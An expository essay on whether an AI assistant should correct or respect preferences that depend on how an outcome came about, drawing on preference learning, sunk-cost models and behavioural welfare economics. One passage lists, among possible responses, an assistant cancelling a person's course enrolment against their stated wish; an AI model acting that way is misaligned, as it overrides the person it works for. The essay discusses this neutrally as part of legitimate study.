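# Should AI assistants respect or correct preferences about how an outcome came about?

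## The four preferences and the assistant's choice

People often care how an outcome came about as well as what it is, and an AI assistant acting for someone has to decide how to respond to that. Suppose a person has paid 90 for a nonrefundable evening course, and a few weeks in, it disappoints them. If they consider only what they would still learn, the tired evenings ahead and the other uses of their time, finishing is worth 20 less to them than quitting. They want to finish anyway because they have paid, and they ask an assistant to plan their week.

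The 20 covers everything that does not depend on having spent the 90. To isolate the payment, we can compare the person who paid with someone who won a place on the same course in a raffle and lost 90 in cash on the train that week. If both continue, or both stop, they have the same money, free evenings and prospects. The raffle winner quits, but the person who paid wants to finish. This is a history-dependent preference, meaning a preference between outcomes that changes with how they came about, even when everything from now on is the same.

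Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, gives the idea an exact form. People usually think of a preference as a ranking of plans. Haskell has the person rank pairs $(h, f)$, where $h$ is everything that has happened so far and $f$ is a plan from now on, so that it makes sense to compare the same plan after two different pasts (a traumatic one and an elating one, say). Fixing the past then gives an ordinary ranking of plans:

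$$f \succeq_h g \quad \text{if and only if} \quad (h,f) \succeq (h,g).$$

Here, history matters when a person would rank the same options differently after two different pasts, even though both pasts lead to the same present situation. For example, the person ranks "finish" above "quit" after paying, but below it after winning the raffle.

### Four ways to care about the past

The course is a case of the sunk cost effect, in which people are more willing to continue something because they have spent money, time or effort on it that they cannot recover. Arkes and Blumer (1985) tell a similar story in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. A man wins a football ticket from a radio station and talks a friend into buying one. When a blizzard starts, the winner decides to stay home, but the friend objects to wasting his twelve dollars, even though both face the same game and the same snow. Arkes and Blumer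 call the friend's reasoning irrational. They also find it in people who stay in an unhappy relationship because they have put so much into it, or keep a terrible job because they trained a year for it.

The endowment effect is valuing a thing more when one owns it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, describe an economist who bought Bordeaux at 10 dollars a bottle, which later rose to 200. The economist occasionally drinks a bottle but would neither sell nor buy one at 200 dollars. Wine is a slightly untidy example, since one more bottle in a full cellar may matter less than the last one did. Kahneman and colleagues also report a cleaner classroom design. Some students receive a mug and state whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices. Others receive nothing and choose between a mug and the money at each of those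 prices. Both groups are choosing whether to leave with a mug or the same sum of money, yet the owners require more money to go without the mug.

A procedural preference is a preference about the process that produced an outcome, such as whether it was fair, apart from the outcome itself. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, begin with university staff who agree with a decision but resent it because nobody consulted them. They also point to litigants, who accept a court's award more readily when they think the hearing was fair. Frey and colleagues argue that economists' models leave out the hearing because they count instrumental results, usually money. They concede that "outcome" can be defined broadly enough to include everything people value, which would make a fair hearing an outcome too.

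A department that ignored its staff this year will probably ignore them next year, so some of their resentment may be about being ignored again. Only the rest is history-dependent in the strict sense.

Effort-based valuation is valuing a thing more because of the work that went into it, whether one's own or someone else's. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, recall that American housewives of the 1950s at first resisted instant cake mixes because they made baking too easy, and accepted them more readily once the recipe required an egg. Norton and colleagues say the egg was probably not the only reason. For their first experiment they chose a plain black storage box, which nobody can customise and few people would show off. Some participants assembled the box and others inspected a ready-made one. The boxes were identical, so a builder who prices the box higher is responding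 to having assembled it.

In all four cases, the past varies while the options from now on stay the same, but the pasts differ in kind. The mug's owner has only received a mug, while the person on the course has spent money and the box-builder has put in work. Effort-based valuation can also apply to other people's work, as when someone keeps an ugly scarf because a grandmother knitted it. Procedural preferences are the most clearly moral of the four, because a person can object to a rigged draw in which a stranger lost. Even the sunk cost effect can involve concern for others. Arkes and Blumer mention people who argued against ending the Vietnam War short of victory because that would waste the lives already lost. Whether or not that argument is sound, it is about what the living owe the dead, and it would be odd to treat it like the football ticket without further thought.

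### What a preference learner can represent

A preference learner is a system that infers what a person wants from their choices, ratings or statements. It estimates a reward function, a numerical description of what the person wants. In the most common version, as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defines it, people compare alternatives in pairs, and the system estimates a function that gives each alternative a single number. The standard assumption is that people usually, but not always, pick the alternative with the higher number.

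A reward function over end states depends only on the final state, such as whether someone has the certificate and how much money is in the bank. The person who paid and the raffle winner can reach exactly the same end state, so this kind of function must score them the same. A reward function over histories depends on the whole sequence of events. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) describes the switch to histories as changing the function's domain from the set of states $S$ to the set $S^*$ of sequences of states.

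Most working systems use something in between, a sum of rewards for separate steps:

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $G$ is the score for the whole sequence. Such a reward is "Markovian", meaning each step's reward depends only on the current situation and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found this assumption in most work on the subject, with a handful of exceptions.

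The sum counts things that happen along the way, so it includes the payment of 90, but the payment doesn't affect the comparison between finishing and quitting. It enters the sum once, as −90 in the week of enrolment, and stays there whatever the person does next. If quitting is worth zero from here on, finishing comes to −110 and quitting to −90, so quitting is still better by 20. A learner that assumes this kind of reward and observes the person finishing can only attribute the choice to a slip or overestimate how much the person likes the course.

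The technical repair is not hard. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, add a running memory $m$ that each step updates and that each reward can depend on:

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, m_{t+1}), \qquad m_{t+1} = \delta(m_t, s_t, a_t).$$

In one of Early and colleagues' test tasks, an agent moves around a square containing a treasure zone. The treasure gives a reward only if the agent has already collected a key from another zone, so the value of a position depends on the route taken to it. They trained neural networks on total scores for whole routes and recovered both the reward and the memory accurately. The scores came from a formula rather than human raters. For the evening course, $m$ could be as simple as the amount paid so far.

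A memory of what happened may still not be enough to account for procedural preferences. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that human evaluators compare what happened with what could have happened, and that they often favour a decision with a worse result if it would have gone well across the plausible alternatives. Losing a fair draw can look the same to the loser as losing a rigged one. The two differ in the loser's chance of winning, which a record of events leaves out.

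Even a learner that fits the history perfectly still has to determine what the dependence on history means. Early and colleagues say that such a dependence may come from a cognitive bias or may "reflect rational drivers" of preference that the description of the situation omitted. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) illustrates this ambiguity with a model in which a person who abandons a project feels a mental penalty equal to $\lambda$ times what they have already put into it. In the course example, quitting feels like −90λ and finishing feels like −20, so the person finishes whenever λ is above 2/9. If λ is 1/3, quitting feels like −30.

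Kleinberg and colleagues treat that 30 as swaying the decision without being part of the person's actual payoff, so someone who finishes the course ends up 20 worse off. On this error reading, a history-dependent choice is a flawed attempt to get something else the person wants. On the value reading, the history is itself part of what the person wants. The 30 then reflects a dislike of letting what they paid for go to waste, and finishing leaves them 10 better off. The behaviour and λ are the same on both readings, which differ only in whether the 30 belongs in the payoff.

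### What the assistant can do

The person on the course has asked for a weekly plan, and the assistant can respond in several ways. It can put the class on Tuesday without comment. It can put the class on Tuesday and mention that the 90 is gone either way. It can ask whether they want to finish for the sake of the course or because of the money. It can argue for quitting, with reasons, and return to the subject next week. It can leave Tuesday free by default and add the class only on request. Or it can act against the stated wish by booking something else over the class or cancelling the enrolment.

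These responses can't be neatly ranked from mild to severe. Arguing is more tiresome than setting a default, but it is open and gives the person something to answer. A default can steer someone who never notices it. If the preference is an error, an assistant that silently complies also does harm, because it helps arrange a loss of 20.

The assistant's response also becomes part of the outcome's history. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argued that preferences may be sensitive to the process of choosing, including who makes the choice. A person might be content to quit the course but furious if an assistant quit it for them. Asking people what they prefer can also influence their answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, write that most alignment research treats preferences as fixed targets to infer. They object that people form and change their preferences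 through interaction, and that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention in it. The same person could easily give different answers on the same evening to "Are you only going because you paid?" and "Do you want to see this through?"

### Two questions that are easy to merge

Deciding whether to model the preference as an error or a value doesn't settle whether the assistant should correct it or follow it. Early and colleagues treat these as separate questions. They imagine a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings, which give extra weight to the best moment and the last one. The agent could spend the budget on a spectacular final day, or it could discount the bias and aim for a holiday that is good throughout. Early and colleagues leave that choice to others, but say the reward model has to include the bias either way.

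An error may be worth leaving alone. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a student who has three projects to finish in a four-week class. Doing one project in a week costs 4, doing two costs 10, and passing is worth 17.5. Any cost in the current week feels twice as large to this student, so the student does one project in week two and puts off the other two until the last week. The remaining work then costs 10 but feels like 20, which is more than passing is worth. A student with no other bias gives up and has lost 4. If the student also feels sunk costs, with a weight of λ = 3/4, quitting feels like −3 and finishing like −2.5, so the student finishes and comes out 3.5 ahead. An assistant that corrected only the sunk cost effect would have made this student worse off, even though the effect is a bias in the model.

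The value reading doesn't oblige an assistant to keep quiet either. Even if the person on the course sincerely hates waste, they would want to know if they had misread the terms and had until Friday to get the 90 back.

There are three main positions in the debate, and a person can take different ones on different preferences among the four. The first is that the assistant should correct the preference, on the view that it is a mistake in pursuing the person's other goals, and help them towards what they would choose without it. The second is that the assistant should respect the preference, on the view that the history is part of what the person values and should count in the plan as much as any other aim. The third is that the assistant should stay uncertain between these two readings and ask the person when the answer would change the plan.

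## Why choices alone cannot separate an error from a value

Preference learners can infer a lot from behaviour, but however many choices they observe, they cannot tell whether a history-dependent preference is an error or a value unless someone first supplies an assumption about what counts as an error. An assistant therefore has to decide in advance whether to treat such a preference as an error or a value.

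### From choices to a reward function

Most preference learners use the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality, in which people pick the worse option less often as the gap in value grows. For two options worth $V_A$ and $V_B$, the chance of choosing A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta (V_A - V_B)}}.$$

Here β measures how consistently the person takes the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always taking the better one. With β = 0.1, they take an option worth 10 more than the alternative about 73% of the time, and one worth 30 more about 95% of the time.

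The learner starts with a candidate reward function, uses this formula to compute how probable each observed choice would be if that candidate were right, and multiplies the probabilities together. Then it adjusts the candidate to make the choices more probable, and repeats until it can't improve the fit. A Bayesian learner instead keeps many candidates and shifts weight towards those that make the choices probable.

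Inferring preferences from choices works well enough for everyday products. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

Rawat and Rust also show that economists use the same formula but explain its randomness differently. Economists usually assume that the person always picks the best option but responds to some things the observer can't see. Machine learning researchers more often treat the randomness as mistakes. Suppose someone takes the apparently worse route one day in ten. An economist would say they had a good reason that day, and a machine learning researcher would say they made a mistake. Both explanations predict the same choices, so even the ordinary noise term contains a small ambiguity between error and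 value.

### The same choices on both readings

For the evening course, we can combine this formula with the sunk cost model of Kleinberg and colleagues. We set λ, the weight on money already spent, to 0.5 this time, so having paid 90 makes quitting feel like a loss of 45.

On the error reading, the reward function is forward-looking: quitting is worth 0 and finishing −20. The 45 is a flaw in planning. On the value reading, the 45 is a real cost, so quitting is worth −45 and finishing −20. Their planning has no flaw except ordinary noise. With β = 0.1, both readings give

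$$P(\text{finish}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1(-20+45)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2.5}} \approx 0.92.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities of what happened under each. Here that ratio is 0.92/0.92, or 1, so the learner's odds don't change, whether they began even or at nine to one in favour of error. Yet the person would gain 20 by quitting if the error reading is right, and lose 25 if the value reading is right.

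Watching the person in more situations does help with a different question. Perhaps they simply like the course more than we thought, and finishing is worth 25 more than quitting whatever they paid. We can test that by varying the price:

| Amount paid | Chance of finishing, error reading | Chance of finishing, value reading | Chance of finishing if they just like the course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
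| 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 90 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 140 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

With enough observations at different prices, a learner could rule out the liking explanation and estimate λ accurately. But it still could not tell whether the λ term was an error or a value, because both readings predict the same choice in every row.

Researchers who call the effect a bias have therefore already judged it to be an error. Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021) say openly in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* that they focus on situations where counting sunk costs is irrational. In one of their examples, a slot machine pays 10 dollars with probability 1/3, and the first round costs 3 dollars and the second costs 4. A gambler with λ = 1/3 who loses the first round feels quitting as a loss of 1 dollar, while playing again has an expected loss of only 2/3 of a dollar, so the gambler plays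 again. Few people would say that this gambler values honouring the lost 3 dollars. But we conclude this from what we already believe about gamblers, and the same equation describes the person on the course.

A similar problem arises when people misperceive their results. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from how each one turns out. Suppose a restaurant pleases someone on half of their visits, but they register only 80% of the good meals. They will behave exactly like an accurate observer whose restaurant pleases them 40% of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that with such a fixed distortion, someone who sees only the person's actions can do no better than guess at random between the two cases. In simulations, their classifiers identified the biased users with an accuracy of 0.500.

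### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the difficulty is. They split a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, where the planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including every bias. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour $\pi$, and looks for a pair that satisfies

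$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Their one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data would not help. A situation can include the whole past, so the result also covers history-dependent preferences.

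A natural reply is that such a planner is absurd, and that a sensible learner would look for the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By that measure, some of the simplest explanations are terrible:

- The person wants nothing at all, and the planner just produces their behaviour.
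- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always gets it wrong.

These explanations are short because they contain almost nothing beyond the information any explanation needs to reproduce the behaviour. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner adds almost no length. So for any sensible account of what someone wants, there is another account about as simple in which they want the opposite.

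Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanations people would accept are much longer than the simplest ones. A good account of human bias would have to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers distort what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture supported by informal arguments, and it depends on what counts as a reasonable programming language.

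The course example doesn't depend on the conjecture. Both readings contain the same instruction, "subtract half the amount paid from the value of quitting". It is in the planner on the error reading and in the reward function on the value reading, and neither program is noticeably shorter. The same holds if the person treats concert tickets and gym memberships the same way, because a general rule can go in either place.

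People constantly judge each other's mistakes, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we must share beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that we could not have learned these beliefs from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions, and compare this to Hume's point that describing how things are does not settle how they ought to be.

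### Learning from people with known biases

With assumptions of this kind, a learner can consider whether a choice reflects temptation rather than preference. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built a learner that accounted for preferences, false beliefs and temptation together. They tested it on simulated agents moving around a small map with a donut shop and a vegetarian cafe. In one test, an agent ate at the donut shop twice and the cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe that avoided passing a donut shop. The learner assigned a 59% probability to the agent preferring the cafe. A version without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the cafe visit as noise.

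Evans and colleagues then showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% said the agent preferred the cafe. This is weak support for the learner. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so the true share could be below half, and the share of people who hold a view is not the same as how confident anyone should be in it. Evans and colleagues themselves wanted future work to find a better standard than human guesses.

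Background information seems to have strongly influenced these judges. In another experiment, people who had already seen the agent choose the cafe twice judged temptation the best explanation for a later visit to the donut shop. When Evans and colleagues left out that background, explanations based on a false belief or a plain preference did better.

The learner could identify temptation because its designers had already defined it. They took the agent's preference to be what it would want if it gave no extra weight to the immediate future, so any extra pull towards the nearest donut counted as a bias. Evans later raised this problem in an interview with Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*. If you promised to clean the house but can't resist a friend's invitation to a party, Evans asked, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?"

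Many systems learn from ratings rather than from people's own choices, so it also matters what the raters are judging. Researchers usually assume that raters add up the rewards in each clip of behaviour and prefer the clip with the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, objected that this assumption can favour a foolish decision with a lucky result, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. They proposed that raters judge regret, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best one available.

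Fifty people made 1,812 comparisons between pairs of clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. The regret model predicted their answers better than the usual model, with a prediction loss of 0.57 against 0.62. Guessing would give 0.69. This means the regret model gave the answer people chose a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the usual model and 50% for guessing. The van's moves involved no chance, so the experiment couldn't show whether raters forgive bad luck. It did show that they care about where the van is at the end of a clip as well as what happens during it.

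Knox and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret model recovers a reward function that leads to the right actions. The proof assumes that people rate by regret, but Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found that ratings also depend on what people believe the system can do, and that priming people with different beliefs changes their ratings. Two raters who disagree about whether a car should take a short road along a cliff may therefore want the same thing but have different beliefs about how well the car drives.

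A learner with a wrong model of the person can draw badly wrong conclusions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the Boltzmann model tolerates more kinds of wrong assumption than a model of perfect choice. But no standard model tolerates a wrong assumption about how heavily the person discounts the future. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the standard models are wrong in most applications, and researchers repair them by adding information about human behaviour by hand. For sunk costs, someone therefore has to specify whether the 45 is a mistake.

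### Giving less weight to feedback that looks biased

Recent work gives part of that job to another AI model. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, start from the same Boltzmann formula but let β vary from one comparison to the next. A language model reads the question and the rater's preferred answer, and gives a score $D$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that a cognitive bias influenced the preference. The score then sets β:

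$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta - D)}}.$$

Horter and colleagues set k to 30 and θ to 0.4 on the larger of their two datasets, so β drops sharply as the score rises past 0.4. A score of 0.3 gives a β of about 0.95, while a score of 0.5 gives about 0.05. When β is close to zero, the formula gives each option a probability of about one half whatever the reward function is, so the learner gets almost no information from the comparison.

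To test the method, Horter and colleagues trained models on simulated feedback in which the biased answer won three times out of four. The trained model gave the unbiased answer less than 2% of the time with a fixed β and 67.6% of the time with the variable β, compared with 42.4% for the original model before this training. The method kept working when they made the judge noisier.

All these percentages measure agreement with an answer key. For some biases, the key follows from arithmetic. In one well-known puzzle, people read a description of a woman named Linda and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

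The smaller dataset lists the "Sunk Cost Fallacy" alongside this kind of error. A sunk cost question can have a right answer if it states the goal, such as maximising a firm's profit. But arithmetic can't show whether a person's dislike of waste belongs among their goals.

The dataset's creators decide what counts as bias when they write the key, and the judge model then makes its own classification for each comparison. On the larger dataset, results improved by more than 80 percentage points over training with a fixed β for each of the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four types where it was close to guessing. The method is therefore good at passing on the judge's classifications, which is a strength only where they are correct.

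Suppose the method is applied to the evening course, and three of four raters say the person should finish because they have paid, while the fourth says the person should quit. If the judge scores the three at 0.6, each of them gets a β of about 0.002, and the fourth rater effectively decides for everyone. This keeps the learner from a common mistake if the three are in error, but it discards what most raters said they cared about if they are expressing a value.

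Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but respond that they reinterpret preferences only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. For sunk costs, experiments can show that a past payment changes what people choose. Calling that change "less rational" is a further judgment, and that judgment is in dispute.

### What further data could add

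An assistant can intervene as well as watch. Biechy and colleagues found that an observer who intervenes can detect confirmation bias, in which people explain away results that contradict what they expect. The observer makes an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, this separated the two types within 16 to 27 rounds. Biechy and colleagues rule out fabricating failures for real users.

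The closest equivalent for the course is to refund the 90, whatever the person then decides. On both readings, the refund lowers the chance of finishing from 0.92 to 0.12, so it shows whether the payment was the reason for finishing. To conclude that finishing for that reason was a mistake, we would have to assume that the choice after the refund reveals what the person wanted all along. A defender of the value reading can easily answer that the refund removed the waste, so the person no longer had anything to avoid.

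The case is slightly different if the person forgets that they paid and then quits. On the error reading, forgetting cleared up a confusion. On the value reading, they lost track of a fact that matters to them, like someone who breaks a promise because they forgot making it. We can't use this evidence without first deciding whether the payment is a relevant fact, which was the original question.

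Choices made before paying look more promising, but they can separate an error from a value only if we assume that the person plans well when they enrol. Suppose there is an even chance that the course will be so bad that finishing is worth 60 less than quitting. If it is that bad, the person would usually quit, despite the 45. On the value reading, quitting really makes them 45 worse off, so enrolling carries an expected extra loss of about 22, and someone who plans well should be warier of enrolling. On the error reading there is no such loss, but someone who mistakes the coming pang for a real loss would be just as wary.

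What a person would choose for others can help separate an error from a value only if an adviser's distance removes errors and leaves values intact. Someone who would tell a friend in the same position to quit may see the matter more clearly from outside, or may be careless with the friend's attachments. They might also hold themselves to a standard about waste that they would never impose on a friend.

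Finally, the assistant can ask. "I know it's silly, but I can't stand having paid for nothing" and "I finish what I pay for" are different answers that a record of attendance could not distinguish. Relying on such answers means assuming that people can recognise their own errors and will report them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann point to evidence that people miss their own biases, and that the order of questions can change how they describe their values. Some people also change their minds after hearing an argument, and treating the later answer as the truer one is another normative assumption.

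## The case for treating these preferences as errors

Calling a preference an error requires an assumption about what counts as one, and economists have a well-established assumption called the bygones principle. A choice can affect only the future, so people should rank options with identical futures alike, whatever happened beforehand. The person who paid 90 for the evening course and the person who won a place in a raffle are choosing between the same two futures, so if the raffle winner does better by quitting, the person who paid does too.

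### Why let bygones be bygones

The past still matters under this principle when it shapes the future or helps to predict it. Kauppinen gives an example of each in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*. An old mortgage is a reason not to move to a worse-paid job, since the bank will pursue anyone who stops paying. A run of failed diets is a reason to doubt the next one. Someone who would be miserable for weeks about wasting the 90 also has a reason to finish the course, but that reason is the future misery. Kauppinen regards such feelings as irrational, so an assistant that agreed might try to ease the misery before planning around it.

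A choice between two concerts shows why the principle is appealing. Suppose you paid 120 dollars for a ticket to hear one band tonight, and then someone gives you a ticket to a concert at the same time by a band you would much rather hear. You can't sell the first ticket or give it away. The 120 dollars is gone whichever concert you attend, so your choice should depend only on which band you would rather hear.

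The same reasoning extends to the other three preferences. Someone who owns a mug and someone choosing between a mug and money will each leave with either a mug or money. Two identical boxes will hold the same things for the same number of years, whoever assembled them. A person who loses a draw goes home with nothing whether or not it was rigged, and afterwards the rigging matters only for what can still happen, such as a complaint or the next draw. Before a draw, its fairness is still in the future, so the principle allows someone to insist on a fair one. It only requires them to let the matter drop once nothing more can come of it, which many people will refuse to do.

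Kauppinen agrees that using the 120-dollar ticket would be irrational, but denies that the fault is inconsistency. You can prefer the second band to the first and still prefer "hearing the first band and using my ticket" to "hearing the second band and wasting it". To condemn the choice, someone has to add that using the ticket does you no good, because nothing you do tonight will make the 120 dollars a better or worse investment. (Kauppinen thinks this is true of tickets but not of every past effort.)

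*Money-Pump Arguments*, a book defending standard decision theory, needs a similar addition. In its formal version of the bygones principle, whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision a person can still reach. People could get around the principle by describing outcomes in more detail, so the book treats two outcomes as different only if a rational person could care about the difference. The principle therefore includes a judgment about what is worth caring about, which its opponents can reject by counting the history as part of the outcome.

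### What honouring the past can cost

A more practical argument is that people who honour sunk costs can end up paying for things they would have refused at the full price. Suppose someone owns an old boat that would be worth 100 to them restored and nothing half-restored. A builder asks for 40 to strip the hull. Both know that the hull is equally likely to be sound, in which case finishing costs another 10, or rotten, in which case finishing costs another 118. The whole job costs 104 on average, so the owner would turn it down at that fixed price.

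Paying in stages looks better because the owner can plan to stop if the hull is rotten. That plan costs 40 and gives a 50% chance of gaining 90, so it is worth 5 on average. If the owner pays the 40 and the hull turns out to be rotten, finishing means paying another 118 for a boat worth 100, a loss of 18. But if the owner's λ is 0.5, as in the earlier example, quitting feels like a loss of 20, so the owner carries on and pays 158 in total for the boat.

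| Boat owner | Pays the first 40? | Continues if the hull is rotten? | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores sunk costs | Yes | No | +5 |
| Honours sunk costs without foreseeing it | Yes | Yes | −4 |
| Honours sunk costs and foresees it | No | Never gets that far | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the losses of people who don't foresee their own behaviour can grow exponentially. Someone with a λ of 0.5 who has paid 100 feels quitting as a loss of 50, so they will pay 50 for one more step, expecting to quit after it. By then they have paid 150, and the next step can cost 75. After ten such steps they have paid almost 5,800, even if there was no chance of a reward. Real people would presumably notice the pattern well before that. Kleinberg and colleagues see the result as a warning about cheap entry offers, such as an investment app's free share for each new customer.

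People who foresee their own behaviour avoid the trap but pass up projects worth starting, as the table shows. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, they lose at most a fraction λ/(1+λ) of the reward this way, which is a third when λ is 0.5.

The boat example is less damaging to the value reading than it first appears. If the owner hates waste, carrying on with the rotten hull is the better of two bad options, at −18 against −20. Their mistake was to pay the first 40 without predicting what they would do next. An assistant could warn them before that payment on either reading, so the choice of reading changes its advice only after the money is spent.

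Economists also have a stricter test of irrationality, the money pump, in which a person pays for something they could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor who has a contract for a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. The professor prefers an assistant professorship at 6,000 to this contract, an associate professorship at 5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the original contract to the associate professorship. A dean charges 20 dollars for each swap. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back and is 60 dollars poorer.

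This shows that the professor is irrational only if the dean knows nothing about the coming offers that the professor doesn't. The boat owner knows the odds and the prices but wrongly predicts their own choice, so the boat example is not a money pump in the strict sense.

History-dependent preferences can protect people from money pumps. A professor who remembered having had the full professorship for free might refuse to pay for it at the third swap. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this defence on the grounds that the chance to keep the contract for free is by then a sunk cost, and that it is irrational to care about it for its own sake. But that reply assumes the bygones principle, so the money pump cannot independently support that principle.

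The endowment effect is harder still to exploit. The dean would get nothing from an owner who never trades, whatever they have and whatever anyone offers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, use this rule of never trading to show that people can be safe from money pumps without having stable preferences between things. Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, proved more generally that behaviour can break all the standard consistency assumptions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Most owners are less extreme, and would sell a mug for no less than 7, say, but pay no more than 3 for one. Nobody can take their money by trading mugs back and forth with them, because they buy low and sell high.

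These owners lose the gains from trades they turn down. Suppose someone who owns neither would value a pen at 6 and a mug at 3. If we give them the mug and they refuse to swap it for the pen, they miss a gain of 3. Likewise, the owner who wants 7 for a mug will refuse an offer of 5, although they would have chosen 5 over the mug if they had never owned it.

Missing a gain is weaker evidence of error than being drained of money. *Money-Pump Arguments* does not count missed gains as a sign of irrationality, because even impeccable preferences can force someone to miss them. Suppose a person can keep accepting more money in an endless series of offers, but loses it all if they never stop. Wherever they stop, they could have had more. This defense does not cover refusing a single offer of 5 for a mug, since either accepting or refusing should be at least as good as the other. But it is hard to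 tell which, because refusing loses 2 if the mug is worth 3 to its owner and gains 2 if it is worth 7.

### Purifying preferences

Behavioural welfare economists, who study how to measure people's welfare when their choices are inconsistent, have tried to answer that kind of question without imposing their own values. In a method called preference purification, they set aside choices distorted by errors, work out what the person would have chosen without those errors, and try to satisfy that preference.

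Infante and colleagues trace the most influential version of this argument to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who advocate "nudges", which steer people by changing how options appear without taking any away. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which they measure by what someone would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

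Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method, described in Thoma's *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2021). The economist first discards only choices that are clearly mistakes, then ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If someone picks whichever of chocolate and bananas is at the front of the counter, neither ranks above the other.

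In the mug example, the person refuses to sell the mug for less than 7 as an owner, but as a chooser takes it over money only when the sum is below 3. If both sets of choices count, the method ranks the mug above any sum under 3 and below any sum over 7, with no ranking in between. If the economist discards the owner's choices as mistaken, the mug is worth 3. Similarly, the person finishes the evening course after paying for it but quits after winning it in the raffle, so the method recommends quitting only if someone has already discarded the choice made after paying.

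Purification is most convincing when there is an independent standard. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy electricity on a needlessly expensive tariff are making a mistake, because the electricity is the same and nobody wants to pay more for it. They deny that there is a similar standard for mugs. In the original experiment, the median owner valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. Infante and colleagues agree that being given a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, but that does not show which of the two prices is wrong.

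They argue that purifiers picture each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that no known psychology supports this picture. To test it, they imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently in a cafeteria. They give Joe unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, leave his feelings unchanged, and call him SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how cake affects his health and how much he will enjoy it, but these facts may not settle whether cake or fruit is better for him overall. If they don't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following his inclination, which still depends on the display. His choices would then remain inconsistent even after all his errors were removed.

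Infante and colleagues make a related point about gambles. Experimenters tell their subjects the probabilities, and a subject who has heard that the chance is 1% would say 1% if asked. Yet some economists model people as if they misjudged the probabilities, and then correct for that error. Similarly, the person on the course knows that the 90 is gone, so there may be no false belief for an assistant to correct.

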